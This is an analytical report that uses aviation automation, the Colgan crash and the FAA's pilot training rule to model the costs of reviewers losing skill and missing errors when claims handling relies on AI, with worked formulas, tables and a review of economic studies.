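On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its airspeed fell too low. The stick shaker activated, vibrating the controls to warn of a stall. The captain should have pushed the control column forward, but he pulled it back. The aircraft slowed further, stalled and crashed into a house. The crash killed a person on the ground as well as all the passengers and crew.

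The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, determined that the captain's response was the probable cause. It also found that neither pilot had been monitoring the airspeed properly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, recounts these findings in *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), a rule that changed how airlines train pilots. The FAA itself judges that the captain was probably surprised by the warning and that the training in the new rule would likely have mitigated the accident.

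The accident shows weak monitoring followed by weak manual handling, the combination Bainbridge worried about. But the NTSB didn't include automation in its probable cause, and its findings don't establish that the captain had ever been good at recovering from a stall. Weak training would explain his mistake just as well as deskilling would.

Researchers often go further than that when they discuss accidents. Haslbeck and colleagues, for example, describe the crashes of Air France flight 447 and Asiana Airlines flight 214 as "indicating lacking manual flying skills". This is their interpretation of two complicated accidents, and an analyst shouldn't treat it as an estimate of how many crashes automation has caused.

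### What the FAA required

Congress responded to the Colgan crash in 2010 by ordering the FAA to require training in avoiding and recovering from stalls. The FAA published guidance on stall training in 2012, and the 2013 rule made it compulsory. Pilots had to practise flying slowly by hand, flying arrivals and departures by hand, coping with unreliable airspeed readings, and recovering from a full stall. Airlines had five years to comply.

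The rule also covers the pilot who isn't flying. In *Pilot Training Rule*, a statement he made as head of the FAA, Huerta said this pilot "has an active job to do" and should be ready to intervene. The rule therefore requires training in monitoring as well as in flying, much as a claims handler might be trained to check drafts as well as to write decisions.

The FAA estimated that the additional simulator exercises would take only 90 to 135 minutes in a pilot's initial training and 30 to 45 minutes in each round of recurrent training. It based these figures partly on timing two of its own pilots doing the exercises in an Airbus simulator.

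Pilots can also learn the wrong thing from practice. In November 2001 American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York after the first officer's excessive use of the rudder broke off the tail fin, killing 265 people. The NTSB found that a simulator exercise in the airline's own training programme could have taught him to respond too violently to turbulence. The 2013 rule requires instructors to learn the limitations of the simulators they use.

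### Putting a value on accidents that didn't happen

To estimate the benefits, the FAA looked for past accidents that the new training might have prevented or made less severe. It found 11 between 1988 and 2009, or one every two years. FAA staff then scored how effective the training would have been against each accident. In outline, leaving aside the gradual introduction of the training, the calculation was

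B = (T ÷ 22) × (s₁C₁ + s₂C₂ + … + s₁₁C₁₁)

where B is the benefit, T is the number of years over which the training has its effect, C is the cost of each accident, and s is the share of that cost the training would have avoided.

The costs included deaths, injuries, medical care and investigations. The FAA valued deaths using the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 passengers would each pay $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million.

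World Airline News reported the FAA's totals as $689.2 million in benefits and $274.1 million to $353.7 million in costs. Benefits about half as large would still have covered the highest cost estimate. Both totals span the same ten years, 2019 to 2028, so the choice of discount rate has little effect on which is larger.

The estimated benefit depends heavily on the scores. At an illustrative $9 million per death, the 265 deaths aboard flight 587 and on the ground come to about $2.4 billion, or $1.1 billion per decade of the 22-year record. Changing the score for that one accident by ten percentage points would change the ten-year benefit by about $108 million, roughly a sixth of the FAA's total. An analyst estimating the cost of rare failures in a claims office will have the same difficulty, because one or two expensive cases can decide the result.

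Airlines objected that the FAA's 22-year accident record was too long because flying had become safer, so the FAA repeated the calculation with ten years of accidents. The estimated benefits rose by about 17%, presumably because the shorter period still included the 2001 crash and spread its cost over fewer years. The FAA also allowed for other new safety rules that might prevent the same accidents, to avoid counting those benefits twice.

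Most of the cost was probably people's time. The FAA assumed that renting a simulator costs $500 an hour, and found that total costs would be $323.1 million at $550 an hour and $332.4 million at $600. Each extra $50 adds $9.3 million, which implies about 186,000 simulator hours over the ten years. At $500 an hour, those hours would cost $93 million, out of a total of about $314 million. The rest would be mainly the pay of pilots and instructors, plus paperwork. An insurer can use old claims instead of a simulator, so nearly all of its cost would be staff time.

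Airlines thought the FAA had underestimated their costs. They said that they book simulators in four-hour blocks, so an extra half hour may not fit, and that union agreements can limit training hours. The FAA answered that airlines had five years to renegotiate. It left out extra travel costs because it assumed the new exercises would fit into existing training days, but it found that the benefits would exceed the costs even if every pilot needed another day.

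The $689 million includes the value of preventing deaths and injuries, and most people on an airliner are passengers, although AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule* described the sum as a benefit to the industry. The training would have looked less worthwhile if only an airline's own costs and savings had been compared.

The total is also a poor guide to the cost of skill lost to automation. The 11 accidents included a take-off from the wrong runway, a take-off without the flaps set and a loss of control that began with a rudder fault. Training might have helped in all of them, but autopilots played little or no part. The FAA asked whether the training was worth its cost, whatever the reason pilots needed it. An employer can answer the same question about its own staff without knowing how much skill they have lost.

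### Fewer accidents with more automation

None of this makes autopilots a mistake. Airlines told the FAA that the accident rate per departure had been falling for 60 years, while cockpits became much more automated. They partly credited newer technology, such as systems that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground. The FAA agreed that accidents had generally decreased over the previous 20 years, but pointed out that US airlines still had 26 major accidents between 2001 and 2010.

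Better procedures and training also improved safety over the same period, so the falling accident rate doesn't show how many accidents automation prevented. But it is good evidence that any harm from lost skill was smaller than the combined benefit of automation, procedures and training.

Automation can make flying safer overall even while it makes pilots worse at taking over. Suppose that 100 in every million flights require difficult manual flying and pilots mishandle 1% of these, causing one accident per million flights. If automation reduces the difficult cases to ten, but pilots get out of practice and mishandle 2% of them, the accident rate falls to 0.2 per million flights, although pilots are twice as likely to fail when needed. Enough practice to restore their old skill would reduce the rate to 0.1.

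In this example the airline should keep the autopilot, and it should also pay for the practice if preventing one more accident in every ten million flights is worth the cost. The FAA in effect took the same approach when it required more training and left the automation in place. A business case for AI should likewise compare the system with and without maintained human skill, because a large gain over the old way of working doesn't show that practice is a waste of money.

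### From the cockpit to the claims office

The closest parallel to a pilot using an autopilot is a person who supervises a reliable system, rarely does the work herself and has to take over when it fails. A claims handler's recent practice is therefore likely to be a better guide than her years of service to how well she could take over. An insurer that relies on its experienced handlers to cover an outage should check when each of them last decided a claim without an AI draft.

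The manual skills that pilots retained best are of little use in an office. Handling a claim relies almost entirely on the skills that Casner and colleagues found to be fragile, such as remembering what comes next and working out why two pieces of information disagree. Much clinical work with AI also relies on these skills, although a procedure like colonoscopy requires manual skill too.

Office AI also tends to fail with less warning than an autopilot. An alarm normally sounds when an autopilot disconnects, and Casner and colleagues had to disable the warning system to find out how pilots coped without it. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but when a language model misreads an exclusion, the letter it produces looks like any other.

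On the other hand, AI errors are much more frequent than autopilot failures. If a handler reviews 60 drafts a day and 1% contain errors, she gets about three faulty drafts a week. This gives her regular practice if she notices the errors and finds out whether she was right. She also has more time than a pilot. Bainbridge pointed out that the simplest response to a failure is to shut the process down when that is cheap. An insurer can usually let claims wait until the next morning, but a pilot can't stop in mid-air, and a doctor often can't stop in the middle of a procedure.

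Pilots have stronger reasons to pay attention because they are on the aircraft, and they work within institutions that most offices lack. A pilot's licence defines how far a pilot may stray from the approach path, so Haslbeck and colleagues could use that standard to show that a quarter of the long-haul captains fell short. The pilots in that study had four simulator sessions a year. Doctors have licences too, but their licences don't necessarily require regular tests with the AI switched off. To test claims handlers this way, an insurer would have to write the standard, build the test and set aside the time.

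The FAA could also count accidents because crashes are hard to hide, and the NTSB investigates them and publishes its findings. Missed errors in claims leave no such record, so an insurer would have to audit a sample of approved claims to find them before it could repeat the FAA's calculation.

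## Putting a price on missed errors and lost fallback capacity

An insurer that has no record of its missed errors can estimate their number from the AI error rate (p) and the error-catching rate (d). It can then multiply that number by the loss per missed error (L) and compare the result with the hours saved.

### The annual formula

For one year, compared with the old way of working,

net benefit = S − A + E − N × p × (1 − d) × L − F

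where S is the labour saved, A is the cost of the AI, E is the error losses avoided from the old process, N is the number of cases and F is the fallback losses.

The labour saved is the time staff used to spend on each case minus the time they now spend reviewing the AI's draft, valued at their pay. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that the economic case depends on how these two times compare. When people review everything, the tool still pays for itself if checking is much faster than producing the output, as when an AI extracts fields from a document, but not if checking takes nearly as long as deciding the case.

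The old error losses (E) count as a gain because the AI eliminates the mistakes handlers used to make, but its own uncaught mistakes create new losses. An analyst would greatly overstate the AI's value by counting only the old losses, or greatly understate it by counting only the new ones.

The term N × p × (1 − d) × L is the cost of the AI errors that no reviewer catches, where L covers everyone's losses. The UK government's Green Book treats a payment made without any good or service in return as a transfer, which in itself leaves society no better or worse off. A $5,000 overpayment therefore costs the insurer $5,000 but adds much less than that to L.

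When the AI is unavailable, staff handle some cases badly or late because they are out of practice. Fallback losses are the extra cost of those cases.

### A worked example

Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year. The AI saves $1.5 million of labour and costs $0.2 million. The old process let through errors in 1% of claims, 2% of the AI's drafts are wrong, and a missed error costs $5,000. These figures are illustrative, and the table leaves out fallback losses.

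| $ million per year | d = 80% | d = 50% | d = 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour saved | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AI cost | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Old error losses avoided | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Missed AI errors | −2.0 | −5.0 | −6.3 |
| Net benefit | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

If the error-catching rate falls from 80% to 50%, the insurer loses $3 million a year, twice the labour saving. A business case that counted only hours and software would show a net benefit of $1.3 million in all three columns. That figure would be right at a 50% catch rate, but only because the new process would then let through the same number of errors as the old one.

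The labour saving and the error-catching rate can also move in opposite directions. At $45 an hour, a labour saving of $1.5 million is 20 minutes per claim, which could mean that a decision used to take 30 minutes and a review takes ten. If handlers start skimming and finish each review in five minutes, the labour saving grows by $375,000, but they may catch fewer errors.

The formula has no term for reviewers who reject correct outputs. In the *EduPanel* experiment, experts flagged 10% of the correct outputs. At that rate, handlers would reject 9,800 of the 98,000 sound drafts, and rewriting them at half an hour each would cost about $220,000. If 1% of the rewritten decisions were wrong, as in the old process, the 98 new errors would cost another $490,000. An analyst who has measured false rejections should subtract both amounts.

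### When a better AI lets more errors through

Suppose an upgrade halves the AI error rate from 2% to 1%, and handlers respond by checking less, so that d, the share of AI errors they catch, falls from 80% to 50%. Missed errors rise from 0.4% to 0.5% of claims, and the net benefit falls from $4.3 million to $3.8 million. Handlers would have to catch at least 60% of errors to keep missed errors from rising above 0.4%.

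A fall in d after an upgrade isn't always a loss. *Counting the Bandages* models a reviewer who chooses how long to check each draft to minimise everyone's total time, including the time somebody later spends dealing with errors she missed. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and a missed one takes 600 minutes to deal with. While p is above about 0.85%, she lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, and once p falls below that level she stops checking. When p falls from 2% to 1%, the share of errors she catches drops from 58% to 15%, but the upgrade saves her about three and a half minutes per draft and leaves the rate of missed errors about the same.

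In the same model, a reviewer who trusts the AI too much, believing it is wrong 1% of the time when the true rate is 2%, spends about 3.6 minutes less on each draft. Missed errors double, which takes up an extra 5.1 minutes of other people's time per draft, so the total time rises by about a minute and a half. The exact figures assume a particular curve for how the chance of finding an error rises with checking time, but the paper proves that overtrust never reduces missed errors, whatever the curve.

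The paper tested this with an AI reviewer, not people. When the researcher told the reviewer that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

### Short outages and disasters

Fallback losses can be tiny. If the AI is down for 1% of claims, handlers decide 1,000 of them unaided. If lack of practice has raised their error rate from 1% to 1.5%, they make five more mistakes, at a total cost of $25,000. This is less than 1% of the $3 million loss from weaker checking. A stricter calculation would also remove those 1,000 claims from the other terms, which would change the total by about 1%.

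A long outage is much more expensive, partly because the insurer may no longer have enough staff. Reviewing 100,000 drafts at ten minutes each takes a third of the hours that handlers used to spend deciding the claims by hand. If the insurer has cut its staff to match and the AI fails for a month, the remaining handlers can decide only about 2,800 of that month's 8,300 claims, even at their old speed. At an assumed $200 per delayed claim, the backlog costs $1.1 million.

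Rare catastrophes can also account for most of the expected loss. Suppose that once in 50 years, on average, the AI fails just after a major storm, and the cost rises by $100 million because handlers can't settle claims without it. The expected loss is $2 million a year, 80 times the loss from the short outage.

Fallback also matters more when errors are correlated, or tend to happen together. If an insurer misses an average of 1,000 unrelated errors a year, the annual total will usually stay within about 60 of that number. But an AI that misreads a new exclusion will probably repeat the mistake in every claim where the exclusion applies, and handlers who learned the policy from the AI's drafts may all miss it. Once someone notices, the insurer may have to switch the AI off and reopen thousands of claims by hand, in which case the same fault would cause both the missed errors and the outage.

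Using a fixed L understates the cost when losses grow faster than the number of errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes an extreme case. From October 2027, US states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of food assistance, starting at 5% of all the benefits they issue. A state that issues $2 billion a year will owe nothing at an error rate of 5.9% and at least $100 million at 6%, so the average cost of an error is a poor estimate of the cost of the one that crosses the threshold.

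### Three ways to value the loss

The calculations so far use expected loss, which multiplies each cost by how often it will happen. This works well for frequent, moderate errors. But it leaves out harms that nobody has priced, and it treats a guaranteed loss of $2 million a year as equal to a 2% annual chance of losing $100 million, even though a $100 million loss could bankrupt a small insurer. It also requires a value for d.

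An analyst who doesn't trust her estimate of d can instead estimate the cost of restoring the skill. Reviewing 100,000 drafts takes about 11 full-time handlers. Giving each 150 hours of practice on old claims would cost about $75,000 in pay, plus the cost of a trainer. If handlers become 20% worse at recognising misapplied policy terms, they might miss 30 of every 100 AI errors instead of 24. On 2,000 errors a year, the extra misses would mean an expected loss of $600,000.

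The $75,000 is the better figure if the insurer notices the decline and retrains people promptly. It leaves out the errors that handlers miss in the meantime, and it is meaningless if nobody is left who can teach them. It would be too high if the $25,000 outage loss were the only thing at stake, because the insurer would be foolish to spend $75,000 a year preventing it. Retraining also won't help handlers who know the policy but have stopped reading the file.

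Skilled staff also give the insurer the option to switch back to the old process if the AI performs badly. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a change to the system doubles its error rate to 4%. With d at 50%, the insurer would then be $3.7 million a year worse off than before it bought the AI. If its staff can still do the work, it can switch back for, say, $1 million. Otherwise, it has to accept the errors for a year while it hires and trains replacements. The option saves $2.7 million in the bad case, so it is worth about $270,000 a year.

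Economists call this real options analysis. It counts the value of flexibility, which the other two methods mostly leave out, but not the errors handlers miss while the insurer keeps using the AI. It also depends on a probability that nobody knows. The option is worth $54,000 if the chance of a bad change is 2%, and $540,000 if it is 20%. The Green Book recommends the technique for uncertain projects that are hard to reverse, but warns that estimating such probabilities can introduce "spurious accuracy".

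The analyst shouldn't add the three results together, because they partly measure the same loss. For example, a failure long enough to force the insurer back to manual work could appear in both the fallback losses and the option value.

### Official guidance on uncertain costs

The Green Book requires officials to include the costs of risk in an appraisal. In its example of a system outage, these are the impact cost of losing the service, the correction cost of restoring the system, and the prevention cost of making an outage less likely. For the insurer, the impact costs would be wrong and late decisions, the correction costs would be the repair and the reopened claims, and the prevention costs would be the days handlers spend practising without the AI. The guidance recommends paying for prevention when it costs less than the risk it removes.

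For uncertain amounts, it suggests a central estimate with a range around it, or an expected value if the analyst can justify the probabilities. It warns that ranges often fail to capture rare, extreme losses, and that even a P90 value, a cautious estimate that only one in ten similar projects exceeds, can miss them. An insurer should therefore list the storm scenario separately rather than rely on a wide range to cover it.

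Officials must also correct for optimism bias by raising expected costs and lowering expected benefits, preferably using their organisation's record of past forecasts. An insurer that has never audited its reviewers has no such record for d. It could at least assume handlers will catch fewer errors in ordinary use than in the pilot, when managers were watching.

### Break-even values

When nobody knows d, the analyst can work out how low it could go before the deployment stops paying. The Green Book calls this a switching value and requires one for the preferred option. Setting the net benefit to zero gives

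d* = 1 − (S − A + E − F) ÷ (N × p × L)

In the example d* is 37%, with or without the $25,000 outage loss. The break-even rate depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong and on what a missed error costs:

| Loss per missed error (L) | AI error rate 1% | AI error rate 2% | AI error rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 0% | 37% | 69% |
| $50,000 | 0% | 49% | 74% |

When the AI's drafts are wrong no more often than the old process was, the deployment pays even if handlers catch nothing. This is the clearest case for the view that better AI makes weak oversight matter less, but checking still has value. With p at 1% and L at $5,000, a fall in d from 80% to 50% costs $1.5 million a year.

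The value of a check depends on L as well. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a simple rule for when a review is worth its cost. If reviewers introduce no errors of their own, the rule reduces to

p × d × L > c

where c is the cost of one review. Ten minutes of a handler's time costs $7.50. With p at 2% and d at 50%, the review prevents an expected loss of $50 when L is $5,000, but only $5 when L is $500. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found the same pattern in a case study of environmental AI. When a missed case cost 5 units, sending doubtful cases to a person was slightly more expensive than full automation (0.275 against 0.268). When a miss cost 100, it was 78% cheaper.

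A break-even value is useful only when compared with an estimate of d. The published experiments suggested a starting range of 45% to 60% for the claims office. This range is above the break-even value of 37% and gives a net benefit of $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so the deployment appears to pass comfortably.

But if the old process let through errors in only 0.5% of claims, not 1%, the break-even rate would rise to 62% and the deployment would lose money across the whole range. Few offices have audited their old process carefully enough to tell 0.5% from 1%. An insurer planning to deploy AI should therefore audit a sample of its manual decisions first, because there will be no new ones to audit after the switch.

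### Published evaluations

No published AI business case or health economic evaluation seems to account for reviewers catching fewer errors over time. The Tuck researchers' model of skill decay includes this decline, but it is theoretical rather than an appraisal of a real system.

Health economists have studied related questions but do not appear to have priced the loss of clinicians' skills. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine*, reviewed 48 evaluations published between 2013 and 2023, covering 50 sets of results. The AI saved money or was cost-effective in 89% of the main analyses. Forty of the 50 sets of results accounted for how well the AI performed, but only six accounted for whether clinicians followed its advice. Those six reported net benefits about $1,200 lower per person, though the confidence interval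 runs from $2,821 lower to $421 higher. Nearly half of the evaluations projected results over a lifetime, and clinicians' skills may well change in that time. Zhang and colleagues didn't record whether any evaluation allowed for such changes, so some may have.

El Arab and Al Moosa (2025), in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*, found that many of the 19 studies they reviewed used static models, and that only four included indirect costs. A static model leaves out both improvements in the AI and any decline in its users' skills, so it could be biased in either direction. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, similarly criticizes colonoscopy models, many of which assume that the AI fits perfectly into doctors' work. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* found that few studies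 compared their projections with what happened after deployment.

The reporting standard for health economic evaluations of AI, *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024), lists 38 items that researchers should report, but none concerns users who lose skill. Two concern AI that learns over time, which the checklist's developers say nobody had yet observed in a health intervention.

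Outside medicine, the nearest published case is Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food assistance, in which an AI compares each applicant's documents with what the caseworker entered and flags discrepancies for an experienced reviewer. The AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors she checks, so together they fix 64% of the visible errors. Checking a flag takes five minutes whether or not the error is real, so the simulation's costs include false alarms. Relying on statistical risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

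In Chohlas-Wood's simulations, the AI checks people's work rather than people checking the AI's, but the reviewer's success rate is still an explicit input. Chohlas-Wood tested other values for this rate, but it never falls during a simulation. If it fell from 80% to 60%, the share of visible errors corrected would fall from 64% to 48%.

Colonoscopy is the one field with both an economic model and a measurement of lost skill. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence for screening colonoscopy* (2022) simulated screening with and without AI. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, the simulation projected savings of $57 per person screened and $290 million a year across the United States, assuming that the gains seen in trials would persist through repeated rounds of screening. The same review reports that in another simulation, AI was cost-effective if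 it raised the average adenoma detection rate from 26% to at least 30%, or if it cost less than $579 per procedure.

A rough calculation shows how lost skill could affect that result. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which AI raised detection by 20%. That would raise a 26% detection rate to about 31%, a gain of 5.2 percentage points. Suppose a hospital uses AI in four out of five procedures, and detection in the fifth falls by six points, as in the Polish study. The net gain is (4 × 5.2 − 6) ÷ 4 = 3.7 points per AI procedure, just short of the four points required. If detection instead falls by 1.1 points, as it did among experienced doctors in Norway (a fall that was not statistically significant), the net gain is 4.9 points, which exceeds the requirement.

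## Projecting the cost over several years

The result of the annual formula can change from year to year, because handlers who mostly approve drafts may lose a little more skill each year and the AI may make fewer errors with each upgrade. An insurer planning a five-year deployment has to project both changes.

A one-year pilot is a poor basis for projecting the cost over several years, even if it measures missed errors. A slow loss of skill has barely begun after a year, so multiplying the first year's cost by five leaves out most of the cost of that loss.

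### How skill fades and returns

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a manager who decides how much of a worker's job to give to AI, when the worker keeps her skill only by doing the job herself. Her skill changes over time according to

dS/dt = κ × S_max × (1 − u) − κ × S

Here S is her unassisted skill, though in the annual formula it meant the labour saved. S_max is the most skill she could have, u is the share of the work that goes to the AI, and κ is the yearly rate at which skill adjusts. The first term is what she learns from the work she still does, and the second is what she forgets. Skill stops changing when the two are equal, at S = S_max × (1 − u). A worker who gives half her work to the AI therefore ends up with half her potential skill.

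The rate κ sets how quickly the loss happens. At κ = 0.3, half of the eventual loss occurs in the first 2.3 years. If she stops using AI, regaining half of what she lost also takes 2.3 years.

Some evidence supports a gradual decline like this. Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues in which cancer specialists gained from AI at first while their judgement slowly dulled. But the equation assumes that people learn nothing from using AI, which doesn't fit the customer-support agents who worked faster during AI outages than they had before using AI. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their results don't apply where AI builds skill. They also point out that workers might get better at evaluating AI output while getting worse at the original task, and for a claims reviewer that improvement could matter more than the skill she loses.

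### Adopting AI that lowers output in the long run

In the model, a worker without AI produces an output equal to her skill. With AI,

output = (1 − u) × S + (α + βS − γu) × u

The first part is the work she still does herself. In the second part, α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and β measures how much its contribution depends on the user's skill. The γ term reduces the gain as u rises, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Output is scaled so that a fully skilled worker without AI produces 1.

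The simplest case is β = 1, where AI helps experts and beginners equally. If the manager discounts the future at a yearly rate δ, she adopts the AI when

α > κ ÷ (κ + δ)

but long-run output ends up higher than without AI only when

α > (κ + 2δ) ÷ (κ + δ)

With κ = 0.3 and a discount rate of 0.1, these thresholds are 0.75 and 1.25. If α lies between them, a manager who knows exactly how skill will fade still adopts the AI, and output eventually settles below its starting level.

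Suppose α and γ are both 1. The manager gives 12.5% of the work to the AI, and output immediately rises by 10.9%. After a year it is still 7.7% above the old level. It falls below that level after almost seven years and settles 1.6% below it. At the manager's discount rate, the early gains are worth more than the permanent loss, so she hasn't made a mistake. But a pilot of one year, or even five, would show only gains.

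The trade is harder to defend when the person who makes it doesn't bear the loss. Caosun and Aral compare a manager who expects to stay three years (a discount rate of 0.33) with a worker planning a ten-year career (0.10). In their example α is 0.8 and β is 1.3, so skilled workers benefit more from the AI. The manager sets AI use at 0.26, while the worker would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 under the manager's choice but would settle at 0.86 under her own.

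Setting γ to 1 reproduces these figures and makes it possible to calculate output too. Under the manager's choice, output starts about 24% above the level without AI and ends about 6% below it. Under the worker's choice, it starts 15% above and ends 1% below.

The trap in the paper's title is a case where the worker is worse off over her whole career than if AI had never arrived. If only output counts, the worker in this example narrowly avoids it, because the present value of her output is about 0.7% higher than without AI. But she is worse off if she values her skill outside this job at even 4% of what it produces in the job, perhaps because another employer would pay for it.

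A shorter planning horizon also makes long-run losses more likely. At the manager's discount rate of 0.33, the range of α that leads to lower output in the β = 1 case widens from 0.75–1.25 to about 0.48–1.52.

### Five years in the claims office

The skill equation can also project the claims example. Suppose the AI takes over 80% of the work that kept handlers in practice (u = 0.8), κ is 0.3, and handlers start at full skill, S = 1. Suppose also that the share of AI errors they catch falls in proportion to their skill, so that d = 0.8 × S. After t years,

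S = 0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−0.3t)

Everything else is the same as in the one-year example, including an AI error rate (p) of 2% and a loss of $5,000 per missed error.

| Years after deployment | Unassisted skill (S) | Error-catching rate (d) | Net benefit, $ million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 80% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 63% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 51% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 42% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 35% | −0.2 |
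| 5 | 0.38 | 30% | −0.7 |

The net benefit reaches zero after about 3.7 years, when the error-catching rate falls to the break-even value of 37%. At a discount rate of 10%, applied continuously, the net benefit over the five years has a present value of $5.6 million, compared with $16.9 million if there were no loss of skill. Over the Green Book's standard ten years, at its rate of 3.5%, the present value is $0.7 million.

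A careful one-year pilot would find an average net benefit of $3.4 million. If the analyst assumed this benefit would continue, she would value the five years at $13.5 million, more than twice the correct value.

The table shows a steep decline, with handlers losing 21% of their skill in the first year and continuing to lose it afterward. The first-year loss is about as large as the Polish colonoscopy study found and far larger than the Norwegian one did. If the loss stopped at 21%, the net benefit would stay at $2.6 million a year and the deployment would never lose money.

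The link between skill and error-catching matters just as much. Setting d at 0.8 × S applies the loss to every kind of error, even typing slips. If lost skill affects only misapplied policy terms, which make up 40% of the AI's errors and which trained handlers were assumed to catch 70% of the time, then

d = 0.477 + 0.28 × S

The net benefit now starts at $3.9 million, is still $2.1 million after five years, and never falls below $1.6 million. Handlers lose as much skill as before, but less of their ability to catch errors.

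### If the AI keeps improving

The table also assumes that the AI's error rate stays the same for five years. If it instead halved every two years, from 2% to 1% and then to 0.5%, the net benefit would fall to $3.7 million after one year and then rise to $5.1 million after five, even though handlers would by then catch only 30% of errors.

| Five-year present value, $ million | No skill loss | With skill loss | Cost of the lost skill |
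|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate stays at 2% | 16.9 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| AI error rate halves every two years | 20.8 | 16.4 | 4.4 |

The assumed trend in the AI error rate decides whether the deployment ends in profit or loss, because missed errors depend on that rate multiplied by the share that handlers miss. Over five years, the share they miss rises 3.5-fold, from 20% to 70%. If the error rate stays constant, missed errors rise by the same factor. If it halves every two years, it falls by a factor of 5.7 over the same period, so missed errors fall even though handlers catch a smaller share.

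The deployment can stay profitable even if the AI improves more slowly than that. In the long run, handlers in this example catch 16% of errors, and the net benefit is still positive if the AI's error rate falls to 1.5% or less. The error rate would have to fall to about 0.48% to bring the net benefit back to the original $4.3 million a year.

Models have improved quickly, so the error rate could plausibly halve every two years. But it has to fall on the insurer's own claims, and the insurer may respond to a better AI by giving it harder ones. The remaining errors may also be more expensive. If the AI makes half as many errors but each costs twice as much, the expected loss stays the same.

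Better AI can also make skill harder to keep. Singh and colleagues assume that workers learn partly from the cases where the AI can't be relied on, so a worker whose skill is below the AI's level gets less practice as failures become rarer. In their model, the share of her time the firm must keep her engaged to hold her skill steady is

erosion rate ÷ (erosion rate + learning rate × AI failure rate)

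An overseer who learns ten times as fast as she forgets has to be engaged 50% of the time if the AI fails in 10% of cases, and 91% of the time if it fails in 1%.

Effort can fall suddenly as well. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker who decides how hard to work before she knows whether the AI will succeed. Suppose she counts the effort of doing the full job as a loss equal to 20% of the job's value. If the AI works 70% of the time, she still does the whole job herself and output is 100%. If the AI works 90% of the time, she stops trying, and average output falls to 90%. The insurer would see a sudden fall in d after an upgrade, which the smooth skill equation can't produce.

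### Tipping points

The claims example assumes that a fixed share of the work goes to the AI. In practice, handlers may rely on the AI more as their own skill declines, and several models cover this case.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, assume that people give more work to the AI whenever it does better than they would alone. If the share of work given to the AI is fixed, skill settles at a single level, much as in the claims example. If people adjust the share, they either return to working alone at full skill or end up giving everything to the AI and losing their skill, and small differences at the start can decide which.

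The size of those differences depends on how good the AI is. With the paper's default settings, a worker and the AI both have half of the maximum skill, and the worker comes to rely fully on the AI if she starts by giving it more than a third of her tasks. If both have 80% of the maximum skill, that threshold falls to 11%. Better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely and prolongs the period in which using AI looks like an improvement.

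Huang and Vishnoi prove that the gains from AI eventually turn into losses for any worker who starts out less skilled than the AI. But they assume that a person who works alone keeps improving until she makes no mistakes, so she must eventually overtake any imperfect AI. Few claims handlers become perfect, however long they practise. If the AI is better than a handler could ever become, relying on it need not lower output.

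The main result of Aouad and colleagues doesn't depend on a tipping point. In their model, workers rise through skill levels by effort and slip back at a constant rate. AI assistance never lowers output at a given skill level, but it reduces effort, so over time more workers end up at lower skill levels.

This can lower total output. Suppose 60% of handlers are experts who produce 100 units each and the rest are beginners who produce 60, for an average of 84. A better AI adds five units to everyone's output, but the share of experts falls to 40%, and the average drops to 81. A study that compared workers of equal skill would still find that the AI helped all of them.

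This happens only if skills decay fast enough. Aouad and colleagues consider such fast decay unlikely for foundational skills, which people hardly forget, and more likely for advanced or recently learned ones. In the claims office, handlers might remember broadly what a valid claim looks like but forget the exclusions added last year.

Caosun and Aral also find that staff can split into two groups when the AI mostly replaces skill instead of complementing it. Beginners use it heavily and never develop, while experts use it little and reach their full potential. In one example, the dividing line is a third of full skill. If the manager is slightly more impatient, the line rises, and a worker who was just above it can become permanently dependent on the AI.

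### Can the insurer go back?

If the AI turns out badly, the insurer may want to return to manual work, and the value of that option depends on how quickly handlers can relearn. In the claims example, handlers have 38% of their full skill after five years. If the AI were then switched off, they would need about six more years to get back to 90%, according to the skill equation. An insurer that counts on switching back within a few months would be overestimating its ability to work without the AI.

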